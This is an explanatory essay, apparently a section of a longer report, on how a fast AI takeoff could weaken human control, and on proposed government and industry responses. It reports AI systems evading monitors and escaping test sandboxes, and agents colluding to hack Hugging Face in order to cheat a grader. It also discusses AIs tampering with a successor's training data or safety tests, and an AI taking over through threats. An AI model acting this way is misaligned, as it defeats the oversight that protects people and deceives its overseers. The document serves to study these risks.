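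A visible takeover might follow much later, when the AI no longer gained anything by pretending. The AI would not need to kill many people, because conquerors usually want to break resistance, and a threat is often enough to do that. In May 1940, German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Dutch army surrendered the next day, although the country had about nine million inhabitants. An AI that controlled a country's electricity, communications and weapons could make a very convincing threat.

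After a takeover, an AI might not have to meet all four of RAND's requirements. It would no longer have to hide what it was doing, and it could take as long as it needed to build robots and search for isolated communities. It might not need to aim for extinction either. RAND's team thought nobody could heat the planet to a lethal temperature by accident, because people would notice and stop the warming. If people had lost the power to stop it, an AI could make the Earth uninhabitable by expanding its industry.

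*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives figures for estimating how long this might take. If fusion power stations produced half as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, the planet would warm by tens of degrees. Humanity now produces energy equal to about 0.01% of that sunlight, so output would have to rise about 5,000-fold, or a little over 12 doublings. At one doubling a year, the heat would become deadly roughly a decade after the industrial explosion began. People could therefore lose control overnight and still live for another ten years or more.

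RAND's findings are much stronger evidence against everyone dying suddenly than against people suddenly losing control. Control could depend on a few computer systems, which an AI might capture quickly, while killing everyone would require reaching people on remote islands and in sealed shelters. Mowshowitz thinks it is unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will pass the point of no return or effectively lose control during 2027. Even if that happened, people could still be alive in 2030.

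The events do not have to come in this order. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that experts worry about people using AI as a weapon as well as losing control of it. A terrorist group would not need to take over the world before attacking it. An AI might also attack too early, because it misjudged how much it depended on people or did not care whether it survived. Either kind of attack could kill billions quickly, but if RAND is right, the power would probably fail before any AI could hunt down the survivors.

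## What a sudden transition means for human control and preparation

People usually keep a new technology under control by finding its faults and fixing them before the next version arrives. A fast takeoff leaves less time for this. Even if AI became no harder to align, people could lose control because they couldn't notice and correct mistakes quickly enough.

### How speed weakens control

Suppose a company needs three months to test a model thoroughly, work out why it misbehaves and retrain it. At today's pace, it can do this four times during a year's worth of AI progress. If research went ten times as fast, two and a half years' worth of progress would happen before the company had done it once. Yudkowsky's argument that we get only one try would then be harder to answer, because people would have fewer chances to learn from weaker systems first.

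The differences between successive models would also grow. Software efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months, so if a company trains a new model every three months, each model's software is about 1.6 times as efficient as the last. If progress were ten times as fast, each new model on the same schedule would be about 100 times as efficient. Safety tests on one model would then be a poor guide to the next, and each decision to train a new one would be riskier.

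*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap by producing far more work to check. If someone once spent ten minutes a day checking a colleague's code, a 45-fold increase like the one at Anthropic would raise that to seven and a half hours. Automation can also reduce oversight, since a company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors because they no longer do the work themselves. A handful of people might then decide which dangerous abilities to develop, with few colleagues in a position to object.

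A misaligned AI that does research could also pass its goals on to its successor. It might put misleading examples into the successor's training data, or change the safety tests so that a flawed successor passes. If each new generation has a 5% chance of picking up such a flaw, a company that checks thoroughly every second generation faces about a 10% chance that a flaw has slipped in since the last check. If ten generations pass between checks, the chance is about 40%, and the company may not know which model was the last good one.

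There is little direct evidence about how likely this is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested whether models would continue sabotage. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.7 did not appear to do so. AISI tested only a limited number of scenarios, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

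### Harder to monitor

AI agents now do so much that people can't realistically follow it without more AI, according to a researcher cited in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Companies therefore often use one AI to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts), or both.

In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight of AI systems might break down. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties oversight depends on had weakened, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

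The Chinese news site iFeng reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. A monitor can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when researchers ask them to, though they still struggle to keep this up for tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often they do it unprompted.

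AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what an AI can reach. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

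These results measure what models can do when asked, which is different from what they would choose to do. They still matter for a fast takeoff. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points out that developers can't yet guarantee that AI will behave as intended, so they rely on catching it when it doesn't. If models get better at avoiding monitors as their general ability grows, monitoring will be least reliable when progress is fastest.

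### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during tests of their hacking ability in July 2026. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, which led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were supposed to work separately but had sent one another 70,000 messages, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

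The agents were trying to pass a test, not to seize power. They had found a way to produce the answers by cheating, but expected the automated grader to notice. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so they could trick it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the grader in use never made the check they were worried about, so they gained nothing. Some agents refused to join in. One that had doubts went ahead after another agent gave it permission without the authority to do so.

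OpenAI took about a week to discover the break-in. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know the board existed.

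OpenAI already had software for monitoring its agents' reasoning but had not run it on these tests. It believes the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The incident is therefore better evidence that companies can fail to use their safeguards than that safeguards don't work. The break-in wasn't an isolated case. Olson (2026) writes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, although most caused no known harm.

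Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Staff are now expected to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. People normally learn from failures this way, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". But about eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the discovery of what the agents had done. If AI progress were ten times faster, about a year and a half of progress at today's pace would have happened in that time.

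### Whether safety can keep up

AI can speed up safety research too. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems working on their own found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. Automated researchers also leave detailed records, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. If safety and capabilities research both went ten times as fast, each new ability would still arrive with as much safety research behind it as at the old pace.

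Safety research may be harder to speed up, though, because safety is harder to measure. A computer can count the problems a model solves, but it can't easily detect whether a model has stopped misbehaving or has learned to hide it. Researchers could use AI to check AI, but the checker may itself be misaligned, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to make such checks reliable. Automation may give human researchers more time for oversight, but their employer could tell them to spend it making models more capable.

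Defence against attacks has similar limits. In computer security, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI, although organisations still take time to install fixes. The lag between viruses and vaccines would be harder to close. Suppose AI cuts vaccine design time from four weeks to almost nothing, but making and distributing the vaccine still takes 14 weeks. An outbreak that doubles every week would grow about 16,000-fold in that time, compared with about 260,000-fold in the 18 weeks needed without AI. The faster design would be a great improvement but would come nowhere near preventing the disaster.

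### Days, months or years

The table below gives a rough judgement of what could still work in takeoffs of different lengths, if nobody slowed them down.

| Measure | Days | Months | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitoring and shutdown | Only if already running | Yes, with some improvements | Yes, with repeated improvements |
| Testing and repairing each model | No | A few rounds at most | Many rounds |
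| Outside evaluators | Only those already inside the company | Yes, if they can warn governments quickly | Yes |
| Government order to pause | Only with legal powers and plans ready | Yes, if officials know what is happening | Yes |
| International slowdown | Only under an agreement already in force | Only if inspections are ready to begin | Countries could negotiate one |
| New laws | No | Emergency laws at most | Yes |
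| Protection against new diseases | Existing stockpiles and clean indoor air | Perhaps a first vaccine | New vaccines and factories |

If the takeoff lasted only days, people would have to rely almost entirely on what they had already prepared. Months of acceleration would probably come first, and that would be the time to act, provided somebody outside the company could see what was happening.

### Three priorities for governments

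Chan, Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and others argue that governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. They give governments three priorities.

The first step is to find out what is happening inside AI companies, which use their new systems internally before anyone else sees them. Existing reporting rules either don't cover this use adequately or don't specify which figures to report. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, how they oversee internal systems and what incidents have occurred. They also want companies to report how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Researchers need those figures to estimate the returns to research effort, which could help to show whether an intelligence explosion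 is likely. The paper suggests that companies could report sensitive figures confidentially and governments could combine them into industry totals.

The second priority is being able to steer and restrain an intelligence explosion. Governments could let a company expand its automated research only if it had adequate monitoring, or could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Such a limit would address speed directly, but governments would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't game. Other proposals are to run some automated research on networks disconnected from the internet, and to develop ways to pause particular research jobs without shutting down a whole data centre. Chan and colleagues also want countries to share information about incidents, rehearse an explosion in war games, and make clear whether and how they would deter one another from rapidly expanding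 automated research.

The third is to prepare society to adapt, which includes making emergency plans for mass unemployment, international conflict or a loss of control, and using AI carefully within government so that officials can respond faster. Governments could require their own AI systems to follow the law, and give citizens and civil society groups access to AI that can detect official abuses. They could also pay for medical defences against diseases that people might design with AI.

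Most of these are options for governments to consider. Chan and colleagues do not specify which companies the stricter rules should cover or how capable a system must be before those rules apply. Those details will be hard to settle in a hurry, which supports the argument for starting now.

### A threshold and some resident inspectors

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company can meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration through a doubling of progress, whether observed or expected. It also meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

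On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that in a document dated the day before, the company wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably did not meet it. The two statements are compatible because the document was about a single model, while the announcement was about where the company's research is heading.

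Meeting the threshold does not commit Anthropic to slowing down. The company plans to do ambitious research on security, log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans to test Claude's behaviour systematically and publish risk reports with outside review. Its recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. They say developers should be able to argue convincingly that even their own chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet that standard if its rivals don't. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, so the threshold is better understood as a warning about risks that may come later.

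Outside evaluators can check some of what companies say. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees' and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

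This is a real improvement on relying on the companies' own statements, but the evaluators need the companies' invitation and have no power to stop anything. Redactions can also leave the public with little information, as they did in METR's assessment of Anthropic in October. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to accept auditors or supervisors, and point to America's nuclear and banking regulators as models.

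### Slowing down together

A company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that this was part of Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge to pause. OpenAI's two-week pause shows that a company can stop some work by itself after a frightening incident, but two weeks is too short to show whether pausing alone makes a company fall behind.

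A joint slowdown would largely avoid this problem if each company could be sure that the others were complying. Amodei and Christiano have both called for development to slow, but checking compliance would be difficult. Inspectors can find large data centres and count chips, but they would also have to know what the chips were doing, because the same chips can serve customers or run automated researchers. Chan and colleagues refer readers to *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, for ideas on how to verify an agreement and deter others from racing ahead.

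Cheating also becomes more rewarding as research speeds up, because a few months of secret work could bring years of progress. Inspectors would therefore have to detect violations within weeks, which is a good reason to have an inspection system working before any intelligence explosion begins.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

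Casar has also called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. This would restrict less existing AI, but lawmakers would have to define the term carefully. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a broad definition would ban ordinary work at AI companies. A ban only on research done without people would be clearer, but a company could evade it by keeping one employee to approve whatever the AI proposed.

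Any slowdown also delays the benefits of AI. If advanced AI would cure a disease, a year's delay means another year of deaths from it. Governments could also abuse emergency powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow research everywhere except at a favoured company, which might give that company the kind of lead that makes a takeoff dangerous.

A pause could also make the eventual takeoff faster. If the computing power for running AI kept growing about 2.5-fold a year through a two-year pause in research, companies would have about six times as much when it ended. In Cotra's simple model, they would make progress about 2.5 times as fast, and they could also train much larger models immediately. Governments could reduce this danger by also limiting chip production, or by capping the pace of development after the pause. Otherwise, the benefit would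 depend on whether safety researchers achieved enough in those two years to make up for the faster restart.

### What can't wait for AI's help

If people succeed in building an aligned superintelligence, they could ask it to solve many of their other problems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving those problems until then, because some will arise first. AI too weak to solve the world's problems might still help somebody design a new weapon or seize control of a government.

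Other problems have solutions that work only early on. Countries might agree to share the power of advanced AI if they negotiate before any of them knows which will be ahead. A country with a commanding lead has much less reason to sign. Slow institutions also have to begin reforming well before they need to act quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend spreading data centres and the chip industry across several democracies, and removing rules that needlessly prevent governments from using advanced AI. They also suggest building AI tools for negotiation and decision-making now, so that people are already using them when an intelligence explosion begins.

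By the same reasoning, people can postpone a problem if trustworthy AI will be available before it becomes urgent, and if nobody can settle it irreversibly in the meantime. For example, people can probably wait to decide how best to use the resources of other planets, but they might need to decide sooner who may claim them, because whoever got there first could take most of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start work early on rules for such claims and for the rights of digital beings.

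The speed of the takeoff affects how much people can safely postpone. If AI takes ten years to go from giving good political advice to being able to overpower governments, people will have time to use the advice. If it takes ten weeks, they may still be deciding whether to trust the advice.
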